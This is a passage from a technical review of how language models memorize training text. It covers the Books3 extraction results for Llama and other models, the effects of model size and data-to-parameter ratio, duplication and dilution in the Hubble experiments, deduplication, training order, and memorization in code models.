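The table supports opposite conclusions about the ratio, depending on which models are compared. Llama 3 70B has a lower ratio than Llama 3 8B and memorized far more of *Harry Potter*, which suggests that a low ratio promotes memorization. But Llama 3 70B also memorized more than Llama 2 70B, and there its ratio is the higher one, because the two models are the same size and Meta trained the newer one on over seven times as much text. The ratio differs because of the number of parameters in the first comparison and because of the training data in the second.

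Average extraction rates for random Books3 passages also rose from Llama 1 65B to Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 70B. This is compatible with a fixed capacity because Books3 is a tiny part of Llama 3.1's training text, so the model can retain more of it while retaining less per token on average across the whole text. At about 100,000 tokens each, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would total about 20 billion tokens, or a little over 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3.1's training text.

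### Size

Much of the gap between Pythia 12B and Llama 1 65B is probably due to size. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 2.0% for Llama 1 13B, which is close to Pythia 12B in size, and 34.8% for Llama 1 65B. Cooper and colleagues also found that average extraction rates generally rose with model size.

The smaller models had enough capacity to store the book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 12B could hold about 98,000 novels of that length, yet it memorized almost none of this one. A more likely explanation than limited capacity is that larger models learn specific passages from fewer exposures, which fits the evidence that they memorize earlier in training. Small models may also use more of their capacity for patterns that help with many texts. The books study can't distinguish between these explanations.

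Model size doesn't explain the remaining differences in the table. Llama 3.1 70B has only 8% more parameters than Llama 1 65B, but coverage of James Joyce's *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in the older model to 76% in the newer one. Coverage varies just as much among similarly sized models from different developers. For *Harry Potter*, it was 12% for DeepSeek V1 67B, 58% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 96% for Llama 3.1 70B. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues conclude from the extracted text that both models trained on at least parts of some of these books.

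General skill at prediction doesn't explain the difference in memorization either. Qwen 2.5 72B has a lower average prediction error than Llama 3.1 70B and does better on standard tests, but it memorized less of the books.

### Repeated passes and other copies

Understanding AI suggests that Meta may have had trouble finding 15 trillion different tokens for its newer models and trained them on Books3 more than once. If so, the higher token count would have brought more repetition of these books, and a higher ratio of data to parameters would go together with more memorization of them. Meta has not published how many times it used the books, so nobody outside the company can check this.

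The books could also have appeared elsewhere in the training data. Cooper and colleagues note that Llama 3's data included further books from LibGen, a large online library of pirated works. Fan forums, reviews and school essays quote popular novels, and some fan fiction reportedly reproduces long stretches of *Harry Potter* with commentary in between.

The training data for Llama 3.1 70B very probably included at least one edition of the book other than the one in the Books3 file, or long extracts from it. In the first chapter, Hagrid speaks about returning a flying motorbike to Sirius Black. The publisher changed this line in 2004 because it conflicted with later books in the series. The Books3 file has the revised line, but the model generated the original in every setup Cooper and colleagues tried. It also tended to use American spellings where the file has British ones.

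Popularity is a rough indicator of how many copies exist. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues found that more popular books had higher extraction rates from the Llama 3 70B models, and they take this as a sign of duplication. They also reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens.

But popularity alone is a poor predictor of how much of a book a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, 2.1% for *Gone Girl* and 1.2% for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, all huge bestsellers, but 71% for *Waiting for Godot*. The number of complete copies online may matter more than the number of readers. Out-of-copyright classics such as *Frankenstein* and *Pride and Prejudice* are free to republish, and both had coverage above 80%.

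Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study, told Understanding AI that he would expect quotations to lead models to memorize a few famous passages. This is consistent with the results for *Beloved*, where the seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages, both widely quoted online. But quotations don't explain how a model can reproduce a novel from beginning to end. In that case, the training data probably contained the full text several times, in one file or in many.

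Cooper and colleagues doubt that a small number of duplicates fully explains the Llama 3 results. 404 Media reports that they also suspect specific training choices, which could be as simple as leaving duplicates in the data. Meta has not released the training data or fully described its training procedure, so the researchers can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### A book that size did not help

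Larger models do not memorize every text better, and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* is the clearest example. The book is in Books3, but no model had coverage above 0.5%. At the strictest threshold, an extraction probability of 50%, coverage was 0.26% for Pythia 12B and 0.12% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

That reversal is too small to show that the smaller model memorized more of the novel. In a book of half a million characters, the difference would be about 700 characters, or three to four passages of 50 tokens. Some of the extracted text may not be Kadrey's prose. In the less memorized books, much of the text Cooper and colleagues extracted was copyright notices, publishers' addresses, author biographies and lists of page numbers, which recur in many files. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reached 0.25% for *Sandman Slim* at the 0.1% threshold.

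Llama 3.1 70B had still learned something about the novel. When Cooper and colleagues gave it the first paragraph and let it continue for 2,000 tokens, it generated a new monologue and then looped back to the opening. The monologue identified the hero as James Stark, also called Sandman Slim, and mentioned Mason Faim, another character from the book. None of those names were in the prompt, and the researchers could not identify any sentence in the continuation as copied from the novel.

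## Language models trained on more or less data for their size

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the ratio, so several research groups have trained their own models, varying the amount of data or the number of parameters.

### Web text without duplicates

Morris and colleagues trained models of several sizes on text from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. FineWeb's makers had already removed duplicates, but cutting the text to 64 tokens would have made 1–2% of the passages identical, so the team removed those too.

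A model can predict some ordinary text well from general knowledge, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to record with the reference model and 150 with the model being tested, the tested model has stored 50 bits specific to that passage. If the reference model predicts the passage at least as well, the count of stored bits is zero.

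As the team added passages to the training set, the total amount the model stored rose and then levelled off near its capacity, as it had with random strings. Beyond that point, training on ten times as many passages cut the amount stored per passage to about a tenth. The extraction rate also fell, almost to the rate for unseen text.

Too little training probably doesn't explain the fall. The team reused the schedule from the random-string experiments, a million steps of 2,048 passages each, so a model trained on 100,000 passages went through each one about 20,000 times. Commercial developers repeat most of their training text far fewer times.

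### Double descent

Morris and colleagues also found that a model's predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. This pattern is called double descent because, in its full form, the error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

Earlier studies had also plotted error against the size of the dataset relative to the model. Morris and colleagues measured both in bits, using the reference model's predictions for the data and their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for the model. The second descent in error began where the dataset's size equaled the model's capacity, at around 100,000 passages for their small models.

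They suggest that while the data fit in the model, it can reduce its training error by storing each passage separately, which doesn't help with new text. Once the data no longer fit, on this explanation, the model can reduce the error further only by learning patterns that many passages share, which also help with new text.

That may be only part of the explanation, because the same peak appeared with random strings, which have no shared patterns to learn. A model that has memorized random strings makes confident but wrong predictions about new ones, so its error is higher than chance. As memorization weakens, the predictions become less confident and the error falls back towards chance. This may also explain some of the improvement on web text.

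A model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter reaches capacity at about one token of prose per parameter, since each token carries roughly 4 bits of information. Current language models are trained on far more data than that, so double descent explains little about the difference between a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one trained on 2,000.

### The same ratio at two sizes

Morris and colleagues then tested whether models of different sizes behave alike at the same ratio. Their measure was membership inference, which means deciding whether a given item was in the training data, in this case from how well the model predicts it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They fitted a formula to their small models in which the score depends only on capacity divided by the number of passages. Then they used it to choose training sets for two larger models. At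 64 tokens per passage, the results were:

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Model with 124 million parameters | Model with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

One model was almost 13 times the size of the other, but their scores were close at each ratio. The ratio is therefore a good predictor for the average passage in data without duplicates. The formula gives a score of about 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter.

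Even in these data, some passages were memorized far more than average. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more text than it could memorize, most of it English, and looked at the 20 passages it had memorized best. All but three contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. It had probably learned too little Japanese to predict the passage from general knowledge, so memorizing it greatly reduced the error.

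### Inserting copies on purpose

Real training data contain duplicates, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built a set of models to measure their effect. The core set has eight models, one for each combination of:

- two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters
- two amounts of web text, 100 billion and 500 billion tokens
- two versions of the data, one with extra texts inserted and one without

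The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. Wei and colleagues assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment matters because a sentence that occurs often on the web may also be simple enough for any model to predict. To keep the counts accurate, they deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts.

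The smaller corpus of web text was the first fifth of the larger one, and both received the same insertions. Counting every copy, the insertions totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

### Dilution

On nearly all the tests, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts less well than models of the same size trained on 100 billion, although both were trained on the same number of copies. This is an example of dilution, in which a model memorizes an item less well when the rest of the training data grows but the number of copies of the item stays fixed.

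The inserted texts would have fit easily in either model. Even if every copy counted as new text, 80 million tokens at 4 bits each would take up only about 7% of the smaller model's capacity. The extra web text must have weakened memorization in some other way.

One likely cause is that the model forgets a text between copies. Training on 100 billion tokens took 48,000 updates of the parameters, and training on 500 billion took 238,500. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 updates in the shorter training run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. Wei and colleagues also found that a model did not retain texts they had inserted only in the first quarter of training, which shows that later training can erase a memorized text.

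The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus already predicted a Wikipedia passage measurably better after four copies, but its ability to reproduce 100 tokens exactly, given the first 50, began to improve only at 16.

Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorize passages from popular books better, because other web pages discuss those books. They compared out-of-copyright books downloaded more than 5,000 times with ones downloaded fewer than 100 times. When the number of copies was equal, popularity made no noticeable difference to memorization in the smaller model and only a slight difference in the larger one. This fits the suspicion that the number of copies of a book's text matters more than the book's popularity.

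### Fewer copies for a larger model

At the same duplicate count, the larger model memorized more on every test. The scores below show how well prediction error separates inserted passages from similar ones that Wei and colleagues left out at random. The passages come from the little-read books, and both models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation.

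| Copies of each passage | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the score that the larger one reached with 16. The biographies and test questions show a similar shift. Each column covers one model with a fixed ratio, and its score rises from near chance to near perfect as the number of copies grows. The ratio alone therefore cannot predict how well a model has memorized a particular passage.

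### Does the ratio order the four models?

The ratio might still predict which model memorizes more when the number of copies is the same. The nominal sizes of 1 and 8 billion are rounded from 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, so there are two ways to calculate it:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, nominal size | Tokens per parameter, actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100 billion | 12.5 | 12 |
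| 8 billion | 500 billion | 62.5 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 83 |
| 1 billion | 500 billion | 500 | 417 |

Memorization is strongest in the first model and weakest in the last, as expected if only the ratio matters. The same pattern would appear if model size and corpus size had separate effects, because both favor memorization in the first model and neither does in the last.

The middle two models are more informative because their ratios are close. If only the ratio matters, they should memorize almost equally well. If size has a much stronger effect than the corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model should memorize clearly more, and if the corpus has the stronger effect, the smaller model should memorize more.

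Wei and colleagues plot the results for all four models, but their tables of memorization scores cover only the two trained on 500 billion tokens. Their summary says memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, which allows a rough estimate for the other two. The 1-billion-parameter model would need only a fifth as many copies of a text with the smaller corpus, about 13 instead of 64. The larger model needed 16 with the larger corpus, so the middle two models would need roughly the same number, as the ratio predicts. However, this estimate assumes the effect of corpus size that the comparison is supposed to measure.

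The published numbers therefore don't show whether the ratio alone predicts which models memorize more. A direct test would compare the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 700 billion, because the two would have the same ratio.

The shape of the network also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues trained three models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The deeper models memorized slightly more, even though the ratio of data to parameters was the same.

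### The effect of model size since 2022

The link between model size and extraction was known before these experiments. Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In their sample weighted towards repeated passages, each tenfold increase in size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the rates lay almost exactly on a straight line, a relationship researchers call log-linear.

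Larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages mostly because they memorize more, not because they guess better. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so guessing did not improve with size.

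The GPT-Neo models were all trained on the same dataset, so the larger ones also had fewer training tokens per parameter. The experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of this ratio, and neither can a comparison of Hubble models trained on the same corpus.

Later studies also find that memorization grows with model size, but they don't agree on an exact formula. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites one study that again found log-linear growth in pretrained models and another that found growth in direct proportion to size. Carlini and colleagues had already found that the pattern is more complicated across model families, as it was in the books study.

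Exact-match tests may understate the effect of model size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts near-verbatim continuations, and finds that exact tests miss more of the total risk in larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, larger Llama 2 models assigned a greater share of the probability to slightly altered versions of the text. But in a test on Wikipedia articles, larger models concentrated slightly more on the exact wording.

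### Memorizing in fewer presentations

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize but doesn't explain how many times a passage must appear in training before the model memorizes it.

Nguyen and colleagues studied memorization with the random binary strings they had used to measure capacity. When strings appeared at the same frequency, larger models memorized them after fewer presentations. The strings have no grammar or meaning, so a better command of language can't explain the difference.

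They also found that rarer strings needed fewer presentations than common ones. If k is a string's rank by frequency, the number of presentations it needed was proportional to k^(−α), where α was about 0.7 for twelve-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models. With α at 0.7, a string ten times rarer needed a fifth as many presentations. Rare strings come up so seldom that the model memorizes them late in training, when it has become faster at memorizing. They aren't easier to memorize, since all the strings are equally random.

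The value of α shows how quickly the model speeds up. Suppose that a presentation at training step t adds r(t) bits about a string, and that r(t) grows in proportion to t^β. The string of rank k appears in proportion to 1/k, so by step t the model has stored an amount proportional to t^(β+1)/k about it. This reaches the 100 bits in the string at a step proportional to k^(1/(β+1)). Dividing by k gives the number of presentations up to that point:

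presentations needed ∝ k^(−β/(β+1)), so α = β/(β+1) and β = α/(1 − α)

This puts β at about 2.3 for the twelve-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. At 2.3, doubling the training time makes each presentation about five times as effective. The exponent was nearly the same for every size within each type of model, but in larger models the improvement extended to rarer strings.

To test this directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, since the old strings don't help predict the new ones. It then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The models had learned something about how to memorize, which the team calls meta-memorization. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after seeing them once, predicting at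 least 90% of their digits correctly.

The one-layer models partly explain this. A transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the result at each position. After a model trained on the second set of strings had forgotten the first set, Nguyen and colleagues restored its earlier feedforward parameters. Its accuracy on the first set rose above chance, so the feedforward part must store much of the information about particular strings.

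The attention part appears to learn a reusable way of telling strings apart. A simple classifier using only this part's output could identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of 1,000 unfamiliar strings the model was processing. Nguyen and colleagues propose that larger models memorize faster because their attention parts can pass on more information about each string. It is unknown whether the same process speeds up memorization of ordinary text, since a language model must also learn grammar and general knowledge.

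### Keeping what was learned

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that their results contradict a 2022 finding by Tirumala and colleagues that larger models memorize faster, but support the same study's finding that larger models forget less.

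Some of the disagreement may come from how they chose passages. For each model, they drew small samples of passages that that model had memorized by the end of training. A larger model memorizes more, so its sample may include harder passages, which could hide any tendency to memorize faster. Hubble and the random-string experiments instead gave models of different sizes the same material.

The evidence on forgetting is more consistent. Eichin and colleagues estimated how updates from other training text affect passages a model has already memorized. Those updates tended to undo memorization of frequently repeated passages, particularly in the lower layers, and the effect was weaker in larger models.

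In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found similar interference when they mixed small invented tasks into ordinary training text. In one task, the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. The team trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rarest tasks.

When 100 examples of the comparison task appeared in every hundredth batch, larger models kept more of what they had learned until the next examples arrived. Updates from ordinary text often disturbed the parameters that the task relied on in a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly affected those parameters in a model with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that a larger model has enough capacity to learn the common material well, so that material then causes only weak updates and no longer overwrites what the model has learned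 from rare examples.

These tasks had a general rule to learn, so the results are only indirect evidence about verbatim memorization, but they support the idea that forgetting contributes to dilution. Huang and colleagues also compared training runs that had the same total number of examples but spaced them differently, with one in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. The models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer.

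## Repetition, training order and predictability of the text

A model may reproduce one passage from its training data word for word and not another, even though the data-to-parameter ratio is the same for both. The best-documented reason is that the reproduced passage occurred more often in the training data.

### Finding duplicates

An exact duplicate is text that occurs word for word in more than one place, and a near-duplicate differs in a few words. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced tools to find and remove both.

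To find exact duplicates, their program joins the whole dataset into one long sequence and lists every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order. For the word "banana" the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that start the same way end up next to each other, so the program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours. It removes repeated stretches of 50 tokens or more.

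For near-duplicates, the program treats each document as a set of five-token runs. It measures overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Comparing every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so a method called MinHash compares short fingerprints of the documents instead. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, the chance of flagging a pair with Jaccard index s is:

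1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that a pair is flagged is about 0.04% at an index of 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. A slower check then confirms which flagged pairs are similar enough to count as near-duplicates.

They ran both tools on C4, a public collection of 360 million web documents whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. About 3% of the documents still had a near-duplicate, and 7% of the tokens were in exact duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates.

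### The effect on copying

Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version, and had each model generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to 50-token copies of training text. The figure was 0.19% with near-duplicates removed and 0.14% with exact duplicates removed. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well or better.

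The ratio can't explain this drop. C4 has about 175 billion tokens, or roughly 117 per parameter for a model of this size. Removing exact duplicates lowered the ratio to about 108, which should have made copying slightly more common if the ratio determined it, but copying fell by a factor of 14.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often several models generated 100-character sequences from the training data. The models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If they had generated text in proportion to its frequency in training, the ratio would have been ten. They hardly ever generated sequences that occurred only once.

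They also drew a million samples from each of two models from Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character training sequences, and the model trained on C4 with exact duplicates removed produced 68,090.

Text that occurs often on the web may also be simple, which could explain part of the steep rise in memorization with repetition that Kandpal and colleagues found. But memorization also rose with repetition in the Hubble models, for which Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random.

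Deduplication does not completely remove the effect of repetition. Lee and colleagues' models trained on deduplicated data still completed passages more accurately if those passages had duplicates in the original data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

### Near-copies that survive deduplication

Near-copies of a passage also strengthen memorization of the original. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) continued training four small language models on text containing invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They used membership inference to measure how well a model had memorized the original passage, then calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same score.

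| Change to the passage | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Order reversed for a tenth of all token pairs | 0.53 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The models evidently memorized wording much more than meaning. The paraphrases kept the meaning but added little to memorization, and those that shared more words with the original added more. Replacing 15 tokens at random damages the meaning, yet a copy altered this way still added 0.43 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

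Near-copies like these are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. If each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the low end for near-copies that close, the effective duplicate count rises from 1,000 to 3,400. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per sequence within 20 edits. Some near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little except the name.

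These sequences are not typical, and the researchers don't expect a randomly chosen passage to have many near-copies. They also added the passages to models that were already trained, so the exact values may differ for a model trained from scratch.

Still, hidden near-copies complicate studies that sort passages by their number of exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined the Pile, the dataset that Carlini and colleagues used, and found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed. For 10% of them, there were as many near-copies as exact copies. Editions of a novel that differ only in spelling and punctuation could reinforce each other in the same way.

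### A worked example with uneven repetition

Suppose a training set has 100,000 different passages of 100 tokens each. The most common passage occurs 10,000 times, the second 5,000 times, the third 3,333 times, and so on under Zipf's law, except that every passage occurs at least once. That makes about 184,000 copies, or 18.4 million tokens. A model with 100,000 parameters would have 184 training tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than Llama 3.1 70B.

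| Copies of each passage | Number of different passages | Share of all training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 52% |
| 2 to 999 | 4,990 | 32% |
| 1,000 or more | 10 | 16% |

The average passage has 1.8 copies, which describes neither the 95,000 that occur once nor the ten that occur thousands of times.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 360,000 bits, enough for 900 passages of 400 bits each (1 bit per character). Storing the 900 most common passages would let it predict 40% of the training text perfectly, while storing 900 passages that occur once would cover only 0.5%. Because training reduces the total error, it strongly favours storing the common passages. If the model split its capacity evenly across all the passages, it would store 3.6 of the 400 bits in each, and nobody could extract any of them.

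A better predictor than the ratio is a passage's share of training, meaning the fraction of all training tokens that belong to its copies:

share = (copies × length) ÷ total training tokens = (copies × length) ÷ (ratio × parameters)

The ratio enters this formula, but it is the same for every passage in the training set, so it can't account for differences between them. In the example, the most common passage has a share of 5.4% and a passage that occurs once has 0.0005%. Adding nine times as much new text would raise the ratio from 184 to 1,840 and cut both shares to a tenth. The most common passage would still have 1,000 times the share that a passage occurring once had before the addition.

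The formula also shows why the ratio predicted memorization so well in Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text without duplicates. When every passage appears once and all passages have the same length, the share depends only on the ratio and the size of the model.

Dilution in the Hubble models is evidence that copying depends on a sequence's share of the training data as well as its number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues' results also support this. Doubling the number of passes through the training data doubled how often the model saw each sequence without changing the sequence's share, and copying became about three times as common. Doubling a sequence's copies within the dataset also raises its share, and should make copying about eight times as common if ten copies lead to 1,000 times as much copying as one and the same curve holds in between. This comparison is rough, since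 sequences with more copies may also be simpler.

A passage's share of the training data is not enough to predict whether a model will memorize it, because larger models memorize passages with smaller shares. The share also doesn't reflect when the copies appear during training.

### Early and late passages

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the test passages only during one half or one quarter of training. The models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and each passage made up the same share of the total training data in all six.

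The model that received the passages only in the first quarter of training did not retain them at the end. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them throughout. Earlier checkpoints show that models can memorize the passages and then forget them once they stop receiving copies.

Comparing the first and last quarters isolates the effect of timing better, because the copies were equally close together in both. In the model that received copies throughout training, they were spread over four times as many updates, so its weaker memorization could come from the wider spacing as well as from some of the copies appearing early.

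After seeing the passages from the first quarter, the model went through about 36,000 updates without seeing them again. Xiong and colleagues describe the usual explanation, parameter drift, in which training on later data keeps changing the parameters and gradually overwrites what the model stored earlier. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training for this reason.

Eichin and colleagues observed overwriting in Pythia models for memorized passages with more than five copies. For those with five copies or fewer, the average effect of other text was close to zero. They conclude that frequent passages need repeated copies to restore what other text erases, while some rare passages survive because other text hardly affects them.

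The study's choice of passages may explain part of this difference. It included only rare passages that the final model had memorized, so it probably left out those the model tended to forget when trained on other text. It also had only 32 passages in each group, and it simulated the updates because Pythia's developers did not save everything needed to reconstruct them.

Much of the memorization in Pythia happens early. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter model already ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize. This is compatible with the Hubble results because the frequent passages in Pythia's data could keep recurring until the end of training, whereas Wei and colleagues stopped inserting theirs.

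### Does compressible text get memorized more?

Text that compresses well contains fewer bits, so it should take up less of a model's capacity and be easier to memorize. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on several open models in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*. They gave each model 100 tokens of a training passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They measured the difference by edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A distance of 0 means a perfect copy, and 50 means almost nothing matches.

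The estimate of compressibility was entropy, calculated from how often each token occurs. A text that repeats a few tokens has lower entropy than one that draws on many. Across 240,000 single passages, the correlation between entropy and edit distance was only about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The researchers then pooled all the passages with the same edit distance and calculated one entropy per pool. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.97 in the four models they highlight. For OLMo 2 7B, the fitted line runs from about 3.7 bits per token for perfect copies (equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens) to about 11 bits for complete failures (about 2,000 tokens).

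The high correlation is less informative than it looks. Pooling averages away the differences between passages, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict the result for a single passage. The pools with low edit distances also contain far fewer passages. Small samples contain fewer different tokens and tend to give entropy estimates that are too low, which could produce some of the trend.

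The measure also ignores word order. When the researchers used zlib, a compression program that takes advantage of repeated phrases, the correlation for the pools was weak and negative (−0.26). So the main result concerns how varied the tokens are, which is only one part of compressibility.

The most serious problem is that the relationship was just as strong for text outside the training data. Huang and colleagues ran the test on about 2,000 passages from LiveBench, a benchmark published after OLMo 2's training data had been collected, and found a correlation of 0.965. The fitted line had a lower intercept and a steeper slope than the one for training text, and the researchers use this difference to distinguish the two kinds of text. In one example, the model continued a table of zeros and came within two token edits of the original. Repetitive text is easier to complete whether or not it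 was in the training data, so the correlation reflects both memorization and successful guessing.

### Odd passages and typical ones

Many people expect models to memorize rare or odd items first, since general patterns don't help predict them. Some evidence supports this. Kandpal and colleagues summarize a 2021 study by Zhang and others that measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much better models predict an item when they have trained on it. The most memorized items were unlike the rest of the training data, but simple enough for a model to learn from one example. Morris and colleagues also found that the passages their small model had memorized best were mostly in languages rare in its data.

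Other evidence shows that models can memorize typical passages first. Pythia 1B predicted frequently repeated passages better than similar unmemorized ones by about step 256, but took until about step 1,000 to do so for rare memorized passages. Frequent text is often highly typical, like the advertisements in C4 or the articles on French communes. A passage built on a common template also has many near-copies, each of which strengthens memorization of the passage's wording, according to Shilov and colleagues' measurements.

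Repetition alone can put common items first, as it did with Nguyen and colleagues' random strings.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Counterfactual memorization subtracts what a model could have predicted without training on the item, so it gives high scores to unusual text. An extraction test counts any exact continuation, including standard phrases that a model could have learned from many other documents, such as boilerplate in source code. A typical passage can therefore be easy to extract even if the model has stored little that is specific to it.

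None of these studies directly compares odd and typical passages that have the same number of exact and near copies. The evidence is enough to reject a general rule that models memorize odd items first, but not to establish the opposite rule.

### Passages that occur only once

Models memorize few of the passages that occur only once, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the text alone which ones. Wei and colleagues found that in the Hubble models, prediction error barely distinguished book passages inserted once into the training data from passages left out. Three other membership inference methods did hardly any better.

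Signals from the training process can help identify memorized passages. Eichin and colleagues combined a model's prediction error on a passage with measurements of how training updates affected it. By step 40,000 of Pythia 1B's training, they could distinguish memorized passages from others with 96% accuracy. But they tested the method on 128 passages, half of them memorized. If only 1% of passages were memorized and the error rate were the same for both groups, about four in five flagged passages would be false alarms. The method also requires a partly trained model, so it can't identify risky passages before training begins.

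The labels that mark passages as memorized are also uncertain. Eichin and colleagues retested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, and 10–20% failed the exact-match test. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between computers, which can change a single token and make the whole passage fail.

Several factors could help a single passage stay memorized: a position late in training, unnoticed near-copies, wording that takes few bits to store, or other training text that happens not to interfere with it. There is some evidence for each, but these studies don't measure how much each contributes. Measuring this would require inserting passages once each at random points in training, with known predictability and a known number of near-copies.

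## Memorization in models of source code

Source code is more repetitive and predictable than prose. An exact match with the training data is therefore weaker evidence of memorization, because the model may have generated the passage without having memorized it.

Much of the repetition is deliberate. Many files open with a licence header, a standard notice of how others may use the code. Programmers copy files between projects, and on the code-sharing site GitHub they make forks, complete copies of a project that they then develop separately. Programs also generate code, often in many files that differ only in a few names. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cleaning step that removed exact duplicates and files marked as auto-generated cut the training data of CodeParrot, a small model that writes Python, from about 22 million files to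 5 million. Even code that nobody has copied is fairly predictable, because strict syntax allows few continuations and programmers share conventions for names and layout.

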